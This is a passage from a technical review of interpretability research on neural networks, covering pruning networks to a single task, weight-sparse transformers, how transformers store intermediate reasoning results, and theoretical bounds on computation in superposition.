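Narrowing the stream alone did not remove the coin's value. The author attributes this to attention, which can look back at the original tokens, so the network can recompute the value at each position instead of carrying it forward. When the sequences contained many coins, the narrower transformers lost expired ones, starting with the oldest. The oldest coins are also the furthest away and have the most coins after them, so age itself may not be why they were lost. These results come from a single informal report on toy networks, so they are weak evidence about transformers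 in general.

A plausible reason for the contrast with modular addition is that a network can ignore an unused frequency by having no weights for it, but needs extra weights to stop fetching an expired coin. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so the weights that fetch a coin while it is useful will also fetch it afterwards unless other weights detect that it has expired. Weight decay penalizes these extra weights, and they do not lower the loss unless the old value takes up needed space or interferes with something else.

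### Pruning away other tasks

A network trained on several tasks needs the features for all of them, so neither the loss nor weight decay will selectively remove one task's features. Someone who wants to keep only one task can prune the rest, and the main choice is which weights or neurons to delete. Magnitude-based pruning deletes the smallest weights, or the neurons whose weights are small overall. It needs no data, but it may keep large weights that serve unwanted tasks.

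Attribution-based pruning estimates how much the loss on the chosen task would change without a given component. The most direct approach is to delete each component in turn and measure the change, but this is slow in a large network. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, use the estimate

|Σᵢ (∂L/∂θᵢ) θᵢ|,

where L is the loss on the chosen task and the sum covers the component's weights θᵢ. One calculation of the gradient gives a score for every component. The estimate assumes that the loss changes in a straight line as the weights go to zero.

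Either method works best if each component serves one feature. Suppose that two features have the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) across two neurons. These directions form a rotated basis, so the features are not in superposition. Deleting the second neuron still damages both features without removing either. The reading of the first feature drops from 1 to 0.64 and that of the second from 1 to 0.36, and each feature now adds 0.48 to the other's reading.

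In superposition, even removing only one feature's direction harms the other features. For example, when three features have directions at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, removing one direction leaves a single line, along which the other two features point in opposite directions. The reading of each remaining feature drops from 1 to 3/4, and the interference between them grows from −1/2 to −3/4. If all three directions had been at right angles, removing one would not have affected the other two features.

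Michaud and colleagues tested pruning on ReLU MLPs with two hidden layers, trained on parity problems like those Bereska and colleagues used. Here the inputs contain six groups of three bits, and a problem can combine several groups. They trained the networks on each group separately and on two combined tasks, one for the first three groups and one for the last three. They then tried to remove the second combined task while keeping the first, by deleting the neurons whose removal least affected the first.

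Pruning alone quickly ruined the task the researchers wanted to keep. Another 1,000 training steps restored it, and since that is too few to learn the task from scratch, part of the mechanism must have survived. But even when they pruned as far as the wanted task allowed, a little retraining often brought back some of the unwanted one. Some neurons mattered to both tasks. How entangled the tasks were varied with the starting weights, and in some networks pruning removed the unwanted task permanently.

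Further training with a different penalty worked better. The team retrained the network on the wanted task while penalising

Σ_g √(Σᵢ∈g θᵢ²),

where each group g contains one neuron's weights. This penalty drives whole neurons to zero, whereas ordinary weight decay mostly makes all the weights smaller. Afterwards the team could prune more neurons, and they could not recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning. As in the clean-up of modular addition, a penalty on weights removed what the training data no longer required.

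Training only on the wanted task, as an alternative to pruning, can fail. On a larger version that combined four groups of four bits, none of 40 networks learned the combined task from examples of that task alone. When training also included each group separately, 27 of 40 did. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer computes an answer for each group and the second combines them. A feature that seems to belong to another task may therefore be an intermediate result that the network has to learn first.

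Michaud and colleagues also pruned a transformer, Llama-3.2-1B, to specialise it in Python code. They deleted MLP neurons and coordinates of the residual stream, then retrained the model on Python. After a moderate amount of retraining, attribution-based pruning worked no better than deleting components at random. They take this as a sign that the features Python needs are spread widely across the model, not concentrated in Python-specific neurons.

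The scores may be part of the problem. On a logarithmic scale, their correlation with the measured effect of deletion was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for coordinates of the residual stream. These coordinates have no special meaning, so deleting one is likely to damage many features slightly.

The team checked whether the unwanted task was gone only in the parity networks. They tested the pruned Llama model only on Python, and they did not test the MLP that classified handwritten digits, which they pruned to handle even digits, on odd ones. Good results on the remaining task do not show that pruning has removed the others.

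### Transformers trained with few weights

If entangled features make pruning difficult, training can be changed to discourage entanglement. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest entries in each weight matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Because this magnitude-based pruning happens throughout training, the network can adapt to the connections it still has. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it harder to spread a feature over many of them.

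A feature with few connections can still be active on every input, so sparse weights don't guarantee sparse features. But Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights led to sparser activations in the residual stream. They also limited activations directly, allowing about a quarter of the values to be non-zero wherever layers read from or write to the stream.

To measure the benefit of sparsity, the researchers used 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected components, that could still do it, and fixed everything else at its average activation. At the same overall language-modelling loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense one. Size here is the number of non-zero weights connecting the components, so part of this difference follows from the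 sparse model having fewer non-zero weights.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The first MLP layer writes two features at the opening quotation mark, one for its location and one for its type. A later attention head uses the location to find the mark, then copies the type to the end of the string.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over the preceding text, and applies a threshold to the result. The averaging is the same operation as in `frac_prevs`, and the network stores the average as the size of a single stream coordinate. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause errors. Similarly capable dense models made the same errors.

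These circuits are easier to isolate, but they still share parts with the rest of the network. Deleting a circuit severely harmed performance on its task, while deleting everything else did not. However, the string-closing circuit uses only nine of its main components' 41 connections, so deleting those components could also affect other behaviour.

If the total number of weights, including zeros, stays fixed, setting more of them to zero gives smaller circuits but a higher language-modelling loss. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect sparse models to reach frontier capability, since a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability.

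They have therefore also begun to use sparse models to study dense ones. In preliminary experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed how the sparse model represented the type of quotation mark and used the maps to apply that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

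A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

Weight sparsity did not eliminate superposition in Gao and colleagues' models. In the more complex tasks, they found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions. They suggest that a little superposition among small groups of nodes may be useful to a model however it is trained. Another possibility is that their models were too narrow, with thousands of dimensions compared with the millions typical of sparse autoencoders.

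## How trained transformers store the results of successive steps

Training also shapes where a transformer keeps the intermediate results that later steps use. These locations are unlabeled, unlike those in a compiled transformer, so researchers have to infer them from the weights and activations.

Four studies, two of them mainly theoretical, describe transformers that spread results over many positions, store several results separately in one vector, or add several candidate answers together in one vector. None of these arrangements requires more features than dimensions. The main experiments tested what information a vector contains and whether the model uses it, but none measured how much the directions of different intermediate results overlap. Judging whether those results are in superposition therefore requires comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions.

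### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a transformer to find paths in trees. Each tree has 16 nodes, each with at most two children. The prompt lists the tree's 15 edges in random order, each as a parent followed by its child, then gives a goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf, a node without children. The model has to write out the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time.

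The network has six layers, one attention head per layer and a 128-dimensional residual stream. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced the full correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

The right first step depends on which branch contains the goal, so the network starts at the goal and works backwards. In the first layer, the attention head copies each parent into its child's position, so that position holds the whole edge. The head also copies the goal into the final position of the prompt. In each later layer, the head finds the edge that leads to the most recently copied node and copies that edge's parent into the final position too. For the path 3 → 7 → 12 → 5, the final position holds 5 after the first layer, 5 and 12 after the second, and 5, 12 and 7 after the third.

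| Layer | Node the head copies | Nodes collected so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, the goal | 5 |
| 2 | 12, from the edge 12 → 5 | 5, 12 |
| 3 | 7, from the edge 7 → 12 | 5, 12, 7 |
| 4 | 3, from the edge 3 → 7 | 5, 12, 7, 3 |

The climb has now reached the root, and the network outputs 7 as the next node. The network has five layers after the first, so it can climb at most five edges.

Linear probes support this account. After the first layer, a probe could identify the whole edge from the child's position with an F1 score of 1.00, up from 0.11 before it. (F1 combines the rates of missed and false detections, and 1 is perfect.)

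The team also tested whether the network uses the copied nodes. They replaced a head's output with the same head's output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height. For layer 3, for example, both trees had the same node two edges above the goal. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance. The trees usually differed in other ways, so anything else the head copied would have changed too. That other content evidently had little effect on the answer, either as information or as interference.

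These experiments did not compare feature directions, but a rough count shows whether the final position has enough dimensions to store its nodes separately. If each node takes 16 dimensions, one for each possible node, then the current node, the goal and five nodes above it take 7 × 16 = 112 of the 128 dimensions, so the climb does not need superposition. With 20 nodes per tree, the same scheme would need 140 dimensions, or 134 after removing linear redundancy, and would no longer fit.

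The final position may also hold other results. On paths of more than five edges, the last two layers fall back on identifying the children of the current node and raising the scores of those that are not leaves. A probe could not detect the children after layer 4, but its F1 score reached 0.98 after layer 6. Adding one feature per node for "this is a child of the current node" brings the count to 128, not including features for position or anything else. The network may not need all of these features at once, so the count does not show whether some of them share dimensions.

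### Other positions as memory

For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time and stores these partial paths at other positions in the prompt, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. These are either commas, which contain nothing the task needs, or tokens whose information the network has already copied elsewhere. Later layers copy the partial paths to the final position and join them where they meet. For example, if the final position holds B → C → G and a register token holds A → E → B, the network can join them at B and move up two edges in one step.

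After layer 4, a probe predicted which edges a register held with an F1 score of 0.93. When the team replaced the registers' contents with those from another tree, performance did not change for paths of up to four edges and hardly changed for five. For longer paths, the replacement had a large effect, though the network's predictions did not depend on the registers alone. The analysis covers only prompts that list edges from the leaves up to the root. Preliminary checks suggested that the network processes other orders similarly but uses different registers.

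The probe distinguished up to 240 possible edges (16 parents × 15 children) using only 128 numbers, but this does not establish superposition, because a probe can predict more labels than the vector stores features. An edge is a pair of nodes, and a probe that adds up evidence and applies a threshold can often recognise a pair from separate features for its two nodes.

Spreading results over positions reduces how much each vector has to hold. A single vector with one feature for each possible edge would need 240 features, well over its 128 dimensions, so the network would have to use superposition or a more compact encoding. When each edge has its own position, a vector needs only 32 features, 16 for the parent and 16 for the child. The 30 node tokens in the edge list together provide 3,840 numbers at each depth.

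This extra memory is harder to reach than the contents of the current vector, because an attention head first has to find the right position and copy the information stored there. A position can also receive information only from earlier tokens. The network predicts each node from a single vector, so that vector still needs room for the partial paths when the network joins them.

### Separate subspaces in one vector

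A single position often has to hold several results at once. *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies how later layers distinguish these results. Its three-layer transformer, again with one head per layer, was trained on prompts of six token pairs and a starting token. Each pair gives one reasoning step, and the model has to take two. For example, with the pairs "a b" and "b c" and the starting token a, the answer is c.

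The head in layer 1 multiplies whatever it copies by two matrices, whose product is V₁, so a copied token a arrives as aV₁. The layer adds this to the token already at the receiving position. The second position of the pair "a b" becomes aV₁ + b, and that of "b c" becomes bV₁ + c. The last position then changes as follows, leaving out anything else the heads copy.

| Layer | Contents of the position it copies from | Last position afterwards |
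|---|---|---|
| 2 | aV₁ + b | a + bV₂ |
| 3 | bV₁ + c | a + bV₂ + cV₃ |

In layer 3, the query matrix extracts b from the last position, where it is stored as bV₂. The key matrix extracts b from the pair "b c", where it is stored as bV₁. The two match, so the head attends to that pair and copies c. Wang and colleagues use the term "buffers" for the differently transformed parts of the vector. A head can compare the current result with the first half of each pair because its query and key matrices read different buffers.

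To test this, Wang and colleagues calculated how strongly a head would match each pair of tokens. The scores were highest when the two tokens were the same, and this pattern grew stronger as accuracy rose during training. The model reached 100% accuracy on new pairs of familiar tokens and over 82% on prompts that included a token it had never seen in training. The embeddings of unseen tokens are still random, so the head cannot have memorised them and must apply a more general rule.

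The table of match scores resembles an overlap matrix, but it covers only the values of one variable as one head compares them, so it does not show whether different buffers overlap. The analysis in the main text also ignores the MLP layers, although most of the pattern remained when the team included them.

However, the head's width implies some superposition among the token values. Each query and key has 64 dimensions, but training used 81 different tokens, which leaves 80 independent features after subtracting one for redundancy. Scores computed from 64-dimensional vectors therefore cannot be 1 for every match and 0 for every mismatch. If every match scores 1, the calculation behind the Welch bound gives a root-mean-square score of at least 0.06 for mismatches. If the embeddings stay close to random, as Wang and colleagues assume, the head compares more features than it has dimensions.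 This is an easy kind of superposition because each buffer holds only one token at a time and the softmax suppresses low scores.

Interference between buffers grows with the number of items in a vector. Wang and colleagues analyse random V matrices, which make the buffers overlap slightly. They calculate that if two vectors of width d each hold n items, and a matching pair scores 1, the interference is typically about (n + 1)/√d.

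| Width | 2 items | 4 items | 8 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 400, as in the trained model | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

At a width of 128, eight items in random buffers produce interference almost as large as the match. Wang and colleagues also set the weights of an eight-layer transformer by hand to take seven steps, with a width of 10,000 to keep interference low. Training can produce better directions than random ones, so these figures are not limits on what a trained network can achieve.

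A further experiment suggests that keeping results apart helps a network learn. With only 30,000 examples, the three-layer model failed to learn the two-step task. The team first tried adding an adjustable multiple β of the identity matrix to the matrices that copy and compare tokens, which earlier work had found useful for one-step tasks. This turns a stored aV₁ + b into aV₁ + βa + b, so that a and b share a space. It did not help. Adding fixed random matrices instead, which put a in an additional buffer of its own, greatly improved accuracy for suitable starting values. The result fits the buffer account, but the experiment tested how easily the network learns and did not measure how the trained network arranges its stored results.

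A model avoids much of the crowding when it writes out each intermediate result as a new token, as in chain-of-thought reasoning, because the next step starts at a new position and can reuse the same buffers. Wang and colleagues argue that two layers are then enough for any number of steps.

### How stored terms multiply

The buffer table above doesn't show that a head copying a vector may copy everything in it, including what earlier heads put there. In layer 2, copying aV₁ + b adds aV₁V₂ as well as bV₂. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tracks all these terms in attention-only transformers. Its theory describes how training changes the weights on tasks that require finding and copying tokens in the prompt.

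A vector starts with two terms, its token and its position. Suppose the token at position i is a, and each head attends to a single position. The vector then gains terms as follows.

| Stage | Terms at position i | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Start | a, pᵢ | 2 |
| A head copies from position j | The two above, plus bV₁, pⱼV₁ | 4 |
| A head in the next layer copies from position k | The four above, plus cV₂, pₖV₂, eV₁V₂, pₗV₁V₂ | 8 |

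The last two terms come from a token e that position k had already copied from position l. With one head per layer, every layer doubles the number of terms. With H heads per layer, there can be up to 2(H + 1)^L terms after L layers, or about 47 trillion for 12 layers of 12 heads. For one head per layer, the formula gives 2^(L + 1), which Wang and colleagues also found.

If the original token and position take up s dimensions and every copy gets its own full subspace, the vector needs s(H + 1)^L dimensions. The tree model has 32 node tokens because its prompt uses different tokens for a node as a parent and as a child. Ignoring positions, full copies would need 64 dimensions after one layer, 128 after two and 256 after three. The trained model has six layers, but full copies would no longer fit in the residual stream from the third layer on. In the model of Wang and colleagues, even one full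 copy of the 201-token vocabulary would bring the total to 402 dimensions, and the residual stream has only 400.

Real attention heads usually cannot make full copies, because everything a head writes lies in a subspace with no more dimensions than the head's width, which is 64 in that model. The original vocabulary and three such subspaces take up at most 201 + 3 × 64 = 393 dimensions, so the outputs of different heads could stay separate if positions took up very little room. But each head must fit every term it copies into its own 64 dimensions, so terms can be crowded within a head's output even when the residual stream has room to keep the outputs of different heads apart.

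A network can also avoid the growth by copying selectively. In the tree model, the climb needs only one new node, or 16 dimensions, from each layer, which is why the earlier count came to 112. The experiment that swapped head outputs between trees fits selective copying, but it shows only that the rest of the copied content hardly mattered, so the network may still have stored some of it.

The theory of Musat and colleagues cannot establish how trained transformers store the results of successive steps, because it assumes that each head writes into a subspace orthogonal to the others. They note that this requires width to grow exponentially with depth. Their main analysis also fixes the matrices that copy information, so the heads cannot learn to omit any of it.

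The experiments suggest that a network may read only a few of the available terms. In a two-layer model with one head per layer, the theory allows 28 independent ways of comparing terms or reading them out. Training mainly strengthened four of them. Three work together to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The fourth recalls a memorised association.

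In deeper models that take two steps, the team removed every such component that did not affect performance. The remaining circuits still had more components than the two steps required, and the extra ones slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. A similar correction might counteract interference in a crowded vector, but these experiments did not test for it.

### Weighted sums of candidate nodes

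Climbing a tree is simple because each node has only one parent, but a search through a general graph may have several nodes to follow at each step. A model can handle this with continuous chain of thought, feeding its final vector back in as the next input without first turning it into a word. In *Emergence of Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) study how a transformer learns to search a graph this way. They use "superposition" to mean that one vector holds a weighted sum of all the nodes reached so far.

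The task gives a directed graph, a root and two candidate nodes, and asks which candidate the root can reach. In their simplified two-layer model, the first layer collects each edge's source and target at one position, in separate subspaces. The second layer compares the current thought with the sources and adds the matching targets. If λᵥ is the weight of node v in the current thought, its next weight is

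λᵥ + μ Σᵤ λᵤ,

where the sum covers every node u with an edge to v, and μ is the strength of the match. Take the edges r → a, r → b, a → c, b → c and b → e, with μ = 1.

| Node | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After two steps, every node within two edges of the root has a positive weight. To answer, the model adds a bonus to each of the two candidates. If these are e and an unreachable node f, a bonus of 2 gives e a score of 3 and f a score of 2. No other node scores above 2, so the model picks e.

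Node c has twice the weight of e because two edges lead to it. If μ were very large, such differences would dominate, and the model would commit to well-connected nodes too early. Zhu and colleagues prove that this need not happen when training shows only one correct path for each graph. Training then changes μ in proportion to

d* − F(μ),

where d* is the number of edges from already reached nodes to the next node on the demonstrated path. F(μ) is an average of this number over all nodes, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. As μ grows, F rises towards the highest number for any node. If the demonstrated node is not the best connected, F reaches d* at a finite μ, and μ stops growing. If training instead rewards the model for predicting any reachable node, μ grows without limit.

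They also trained a two-layer transformer of width 768, which reached 96.2% accuracy. As a stand-in for μ, they measured how much higher the model's attention scores were for edges leading out of the newest nodes than for other edges. The difference levelled off at around 60 while the model learned its first continuous thought. The preference also appeared at the third and fourth thoughts, although training had covered only two. This supports the account of the search, but they did not measure overlaps between the nodes' directions.

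The directions in the weighted sum do not have to overlap. The theory assumes that they are at right angles, and an earlier construction by Zhu and colleagues used three dimensions for every token in the vocabulary. Many nodes can therefore be active at once without interference. Superposition, as Elhage and colleagues define it, depends on how many features the vector must be able to represent, even if only one is active at a time.

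A continuous thought would involve both kinds of superposition if the graph had more nodes than the vector had dimensions. Suppose 10,000 nodes are assigned random unit vectors in 768 dimensions, and the thought is the sum of the reached nodes' vectors. With eight reached nodes, the typical error in reading an unreached node is √(8/768), or about 0.10, so an unreached node would almost never pass a threshold of 1/2. With 64 reached nodes, the error grows to 0.29, and about 400 unreached nodes would pass.

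Choosing between two candidates is easier, since the model only has to find which reading is higher. With 64 reached nodes, it would choose wrongly less than 1% of the time. But the model also has to read the nodes correctly at every step of the search. If interference makes an unreached node look reached, the next layer may follow its edges and add their targets to the sum, so the error can spread.

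## Computing with features in superposition

Errors can spread from step to step in any multi-step algorithm, as they can in the graph search of Zhu and colleagues. Each layer must apply non-linear functions to overlapping features, then write the results in a form the next layer can use.

The residual stream may have too few dimensions for the features, and a layer may have too few neurons for the functions it computes. *Compressed Computation* (2025) uses "computation in superposition" only for computing on features that already overlap, and calls computing with too few neurons "compressed computation". Most other researchers call the latter computation in superposition too, whether or not the input features overlap.

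### Many ANDs from few neurons

Theorists usually study the logical AND, because one ReLU neuron can compute it. If x and y are each 0 or 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 only when both are 1. With one neuron per pair, computing the AND of every pair among n features takes n(n − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 features.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses far fewer neurons by relying on sparsity. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it responds when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of features a and b, one averages the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

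Suppose there are 2,000 neurons, and each reads any given feature with probability 1/10. Then about 200 neurons read feature a, about 20 read both a and b, and about two of those 20 also read a third feature, c. The typical readings for "a and b" are as follows.

| Active features | The 20 neurons that read a and b | Average |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | All give 1 | 1 |
| a, b, c | 18 give 1, two give 2 | 1.1 |
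| a, c | Two give 1, 18 give 0 | 0.1 |
| c, e | Almost always all 0 | About 0.01 |

The 2,000 neurons approximate about 250 functions each. However, some pairs share only a few neurons by chance, so limiting the error for every pair requires a wider layer. In the proof, the width grows as (log n)⁸/ε², where n is the number of features and ε is the largest error allowed. This width grows very slowly with n but is large even for small n. With natural logarithms and no constant factor, 1,000 features need about 5 million neurons, ten times as many as one neuron per pair. The two widths become equal only at around 10,000 features. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their results are asymptotic, meaning that they describe how the width grows and not the sizes needed in practice.

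The layer needs more neurons if its inputs are already in superposition, because each neuron then also picks up interference from every feature in its subset. The abstract gives a width of about n^(2/3) for this case, ignoring logarithms, while a theorem in the main text gives √n. A rough estimate supports the abstract's figure. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, and each neuron's subset contains about n/√d features. If the overlaps have random signs, the total interference is about √n/d^(3/4), which is small only when d is well above n^(2/3).

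Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable. Finding such an AND in a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

### Why computing takes more room than storing

The layer of Hänni and colleagues always computes the same functions, the ANDs of all pairs. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider a network that must be able to compute any chosen list of q ANDs when only its weights are changed. They count the bits needed to write down those weights. Different lists need different weights, so if there are N possible lists, the weights for almost all of them take at least about log₂N bits.

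There are nearly 499,500¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of 1,000 ANDs chosen from the 499,500 pairs, so specifying one takes about 18,900 bits. If each weight holds 8 bits, a single square matrix needs at least 49 rows and columns. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, specifying the ANDs takes about 10,400 bits, which lowers the minimum to 37 rows and columns.

In general, the weights need on the order of q log q bits. With a fixed number of square layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, the network needs at least on the order of √(q log q) neurons, so d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d features. The bound holds for any activation function, even when the network is wrong on a limited share of inputs.

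Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit. The networks use on the order of √q log q neurons and a fixed number of layers, and their outputs are exact as long as only a few inputs are active at once. The table compares these figures for a million features, with base-2 logarithms and no constant factors.

| Task | Growth in neurons | For a million features |
|---|---|---|
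| Store the features, with few active at once | log q | 20 |
| Compute them, lower bound | √(q log q) | 4,500 |
| Compute them, Adler and Shavit's construction | √q log q | 20,000 |
| Give each feature its own neuron | q | 1,000,000 |

Storing features takes fewer resources than computing with them because almost any set of random directions will do, so no one has to specify them, and because the count leaves out the decoder. To compute, a network needs weights that determine which inputs contribute to which output. These weights, rather than the ReLU, account for the extra resources, since Adler and Shavit's bound also applies to a network that only has to put its features into a chosen order, a task with no non-linear functions.

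This is also why the bound is consistent with the slow growth that Hänni and colleagues found. All-pairs AND is a single function, so there is nothing to choose and the counting argument gives no limit. In the version without superposed inputs or outputs, the choice of which ANDs to read lies in a large output matrix, which is not included in a count of neurons. The bound on bits is more general than the bound on neurons, because a deeper network can spread the same wiring over more layers, so each layer can be narrower.

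### Removing errors between steps

An error that is harmless after one layer may become harmful over several. If each step doubled it, an error of 0.02 would pass 1/2 after five steps, and true and false readings would no longer be distinguishable. A network that computes in superposition over many steps needs to shrink its errors before they get that large.

The encoding also needs a large enough gap between a feature's readings when it is true and when it is false. Suppose a feature reads 0.501 when true and 0.499 when false. A linear probe can separate the two, but a layer that combines this feature with another has to use a difference of only 0.002. Hänni and colleagues prove that if the gap can be arbitrarily small, there may be no MLP layer that makes the AND of two such features linearly separable. They therefore require each reading to be within ε of 0 or 1 on every input.

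Adler and Shavit's construction shows how a threshold removes errors. Each output gets its own random set of neurons, which they call an output channel, and both of its inputs write to that set. Say that the output f is "a and b" and uses neurons 1, 2 and 3, while g is "c and d" and uses neurons 3, 4 and 5. Every neuron has a bias of −1. The network averages each channel and counts an output as true if the average is above 1/2. (This example is too small to save any neurons.)

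| Active inputs | Neurons 1 to 5 | Average for f | Average for g | Outputs after the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1/3 | f |
| a, c | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | None |
| a, b, c | 1, 1, 2, 0, 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | f and g |

The threshold works for two active inputs but fails for three. In the last row, d is inactive, yet g comes out as fully true. Thresholding removes small errors but increases large ones, in this case from 2/3 to 1. The next layer can't distinguish this g from a correct one, so the error becomes permanent.

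The basic construction allows at most two active inputs, which excludes the last row. To allow v active inputs, Adler and Shavit multiply the number of neurons by a factor on the order of v2ᵛ log n. An algorithm could therefore require many more neurons, because each of its variables has some value at every item. The compiled reversal program has about seven variables active at once, and going from two to seven raises v2ᵛ from 8 to 896. The lower bound doesn't require this growth, so a better construction might avoid it.

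Output channels also become crowded when an input belongs to many ANDs, because the input writes to all of their channels. The method of Hänni and colleagues works better for such inputs. It gives each input one reusable set of neurons and reads each AND from the neurons that its two inputs' sets share. Adler and Shavit switch to reusable sets for inputs that affect more than q^(1/4) outputs, a threshold of ten when q is 10,000. They report that later experiments by Adler and two colleagues found output channels in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

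Hänni and colleagues place a separate correction layer after each layer of ANDs. It reads every feature and writes it to a new random set of neurons, with random signs. It then rounds each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using ReLUs. The basic step is

3[ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)],

which gives 0 for any x below 1/3 and 1 for any x above 2/3. Rounding fails if interference moves a neuron by more than 1/3, or if three or more active features write to the same neuron and their sum goes past 2. Both are rare when few features are active and n is at most about d^1.5.

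With these layers, a network of width about n^(2/3)s² can run a sparse logical circuit with n features and L steps, where s is the largest number of features active at any step. The network needs 2L layers, half of them for correction. Its output is correct for all but a negligible share of the inputs that keep the circuit sparse at every step.

Rounding only works if the correct values are known in advance and far enough apart. The count in the sorting program is a whole number, so a layer can round it. The running fraction in `frac_prevs` is harder to round because its possible values can be close together. With five positions, they include 1/5 and 1/4, so rounding could correct errors of at most 0.025. Rounding can't correct a feature that can take any value between 0 and 1, because any value in that range could be the right one.

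These constructions are fully connected networks, in which each layer replaces the previous vector. A transformer layer adds to the residual stream, so old errors remain unless the layer writes their negative to cancel them or puts a clean copy somewhere else. There is weak evidence that a trained transformer corrects errors. Hänni and colleagues cite an investigation of GPT-2 small in which small changes to the activations hardly affected the output until they passed a certain size. Rounding would produce this pattern, but other mechanisms could too.

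### Sharing attention heads

The theory above concerns MLP layers, but attention heads are also limited in number. An attention layer might perform more kinds of lookup than it has heads, for example by spreading each kind over several heads. Four heads can form six different pairs, so six kinds of lookup could each use a different pair.

Suppose one lookup fetches the value u with heads 1 and 2, and another fetches v with heads 2 and 3. If only one lookup is needed, both of its heads attend to the right position. If both are needed at the same token, head 2 divides its attention and writes the average of u and v. A later layer that averages heads 1 and 2 then receives three quarters of u and one quarter of v. Heads have no ReLU on the values they move, so a later MLP layer would have to remove the unwanted v.

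The transformers in Brinkmann et al. and Wang et al. have only one head per layer, so they can't show whether training produces this arrangement. A single head can also perform different lookups on different inputs, but then it only has to do one at a time.

### Fifty neurons for 100 functions

A hand-built construction shows that computation in superposition is possible, but doesn't show that training will find it. Braun and colleagues (2025) appeared to have a trained example, a network they had designed as a test case for parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler components. Their network has 100 inputs, usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1, and 50 ReLU neurons with no biases. It was trained to compute the ReLU of every input.

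A network that computes 50 of these functions perfectly and ignores the other 50 has an average loss of 0.083 per feature, after adjusting for how often features are active. The trained network had a lower loss, which suggested it was computing more than 50 functions. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2025) traced the improvement to a different part of the network.

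Braun and colleagues had embedded the inputs as 100 random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection carried the inputs past the neurons, and the network was supposed to output x + ReLU(x). There was plenty of room for 100 directions at right angles, but random directions overlap slightly. If the columns of W are these directions, the residual connection delivers WᵀWx instead of x. The neurons therefore had to supply

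ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − WᵀW.

M is the identity minus the overlap matrix, so it contains the interference between the stored inputs. It mixes a little of every input into every target.

When Bhagat and colleagues trained the neurons directly on this target, they reproduced the earlier results. Without M, the network no longer did better than the half-and-half solution on sparse inputs. A random M worked about as well as the original, and over a range of small values, a larger M gave a lower loss. To check whether M only helped training get started, they continued training a network without M after it had been trained with M. Its loss immediately returned to that of the half-and-half solution.

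The target with M is more complicated, but the network reaches a lower loss on it. Without M, all combinations of inputs matter equally, so 50 neurons can't do better by choosing some over others. M makes some combinations matter more, and the network can concentrate on those. The trained weights fit this explanation, since the neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50 directions to which M gives more weight. However, Bhagat and colleagues didn't work out the full mechanism, and a solution they built from M alone had a higher loss than the trained network.

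### Why squared error leaves out half the features

Removing the residual connection makes the test fair, but training with squared error still gives the half-and-half solution. When exactly one input is active, with value 1, the network's output is a combination of the 50 vectors in its output matrix. Its 100 possible outputs therefore span at most 50 dimensions, while the 100 correct outputs span 100. The total squared error over the 100 cases must then be at least 50, by a standard result on matrix approximation. Computing half the functions perfectly gives an error of exactly 50 and makes no errors on negative inputs, so no way of sharing neurons can achieve a lower error.

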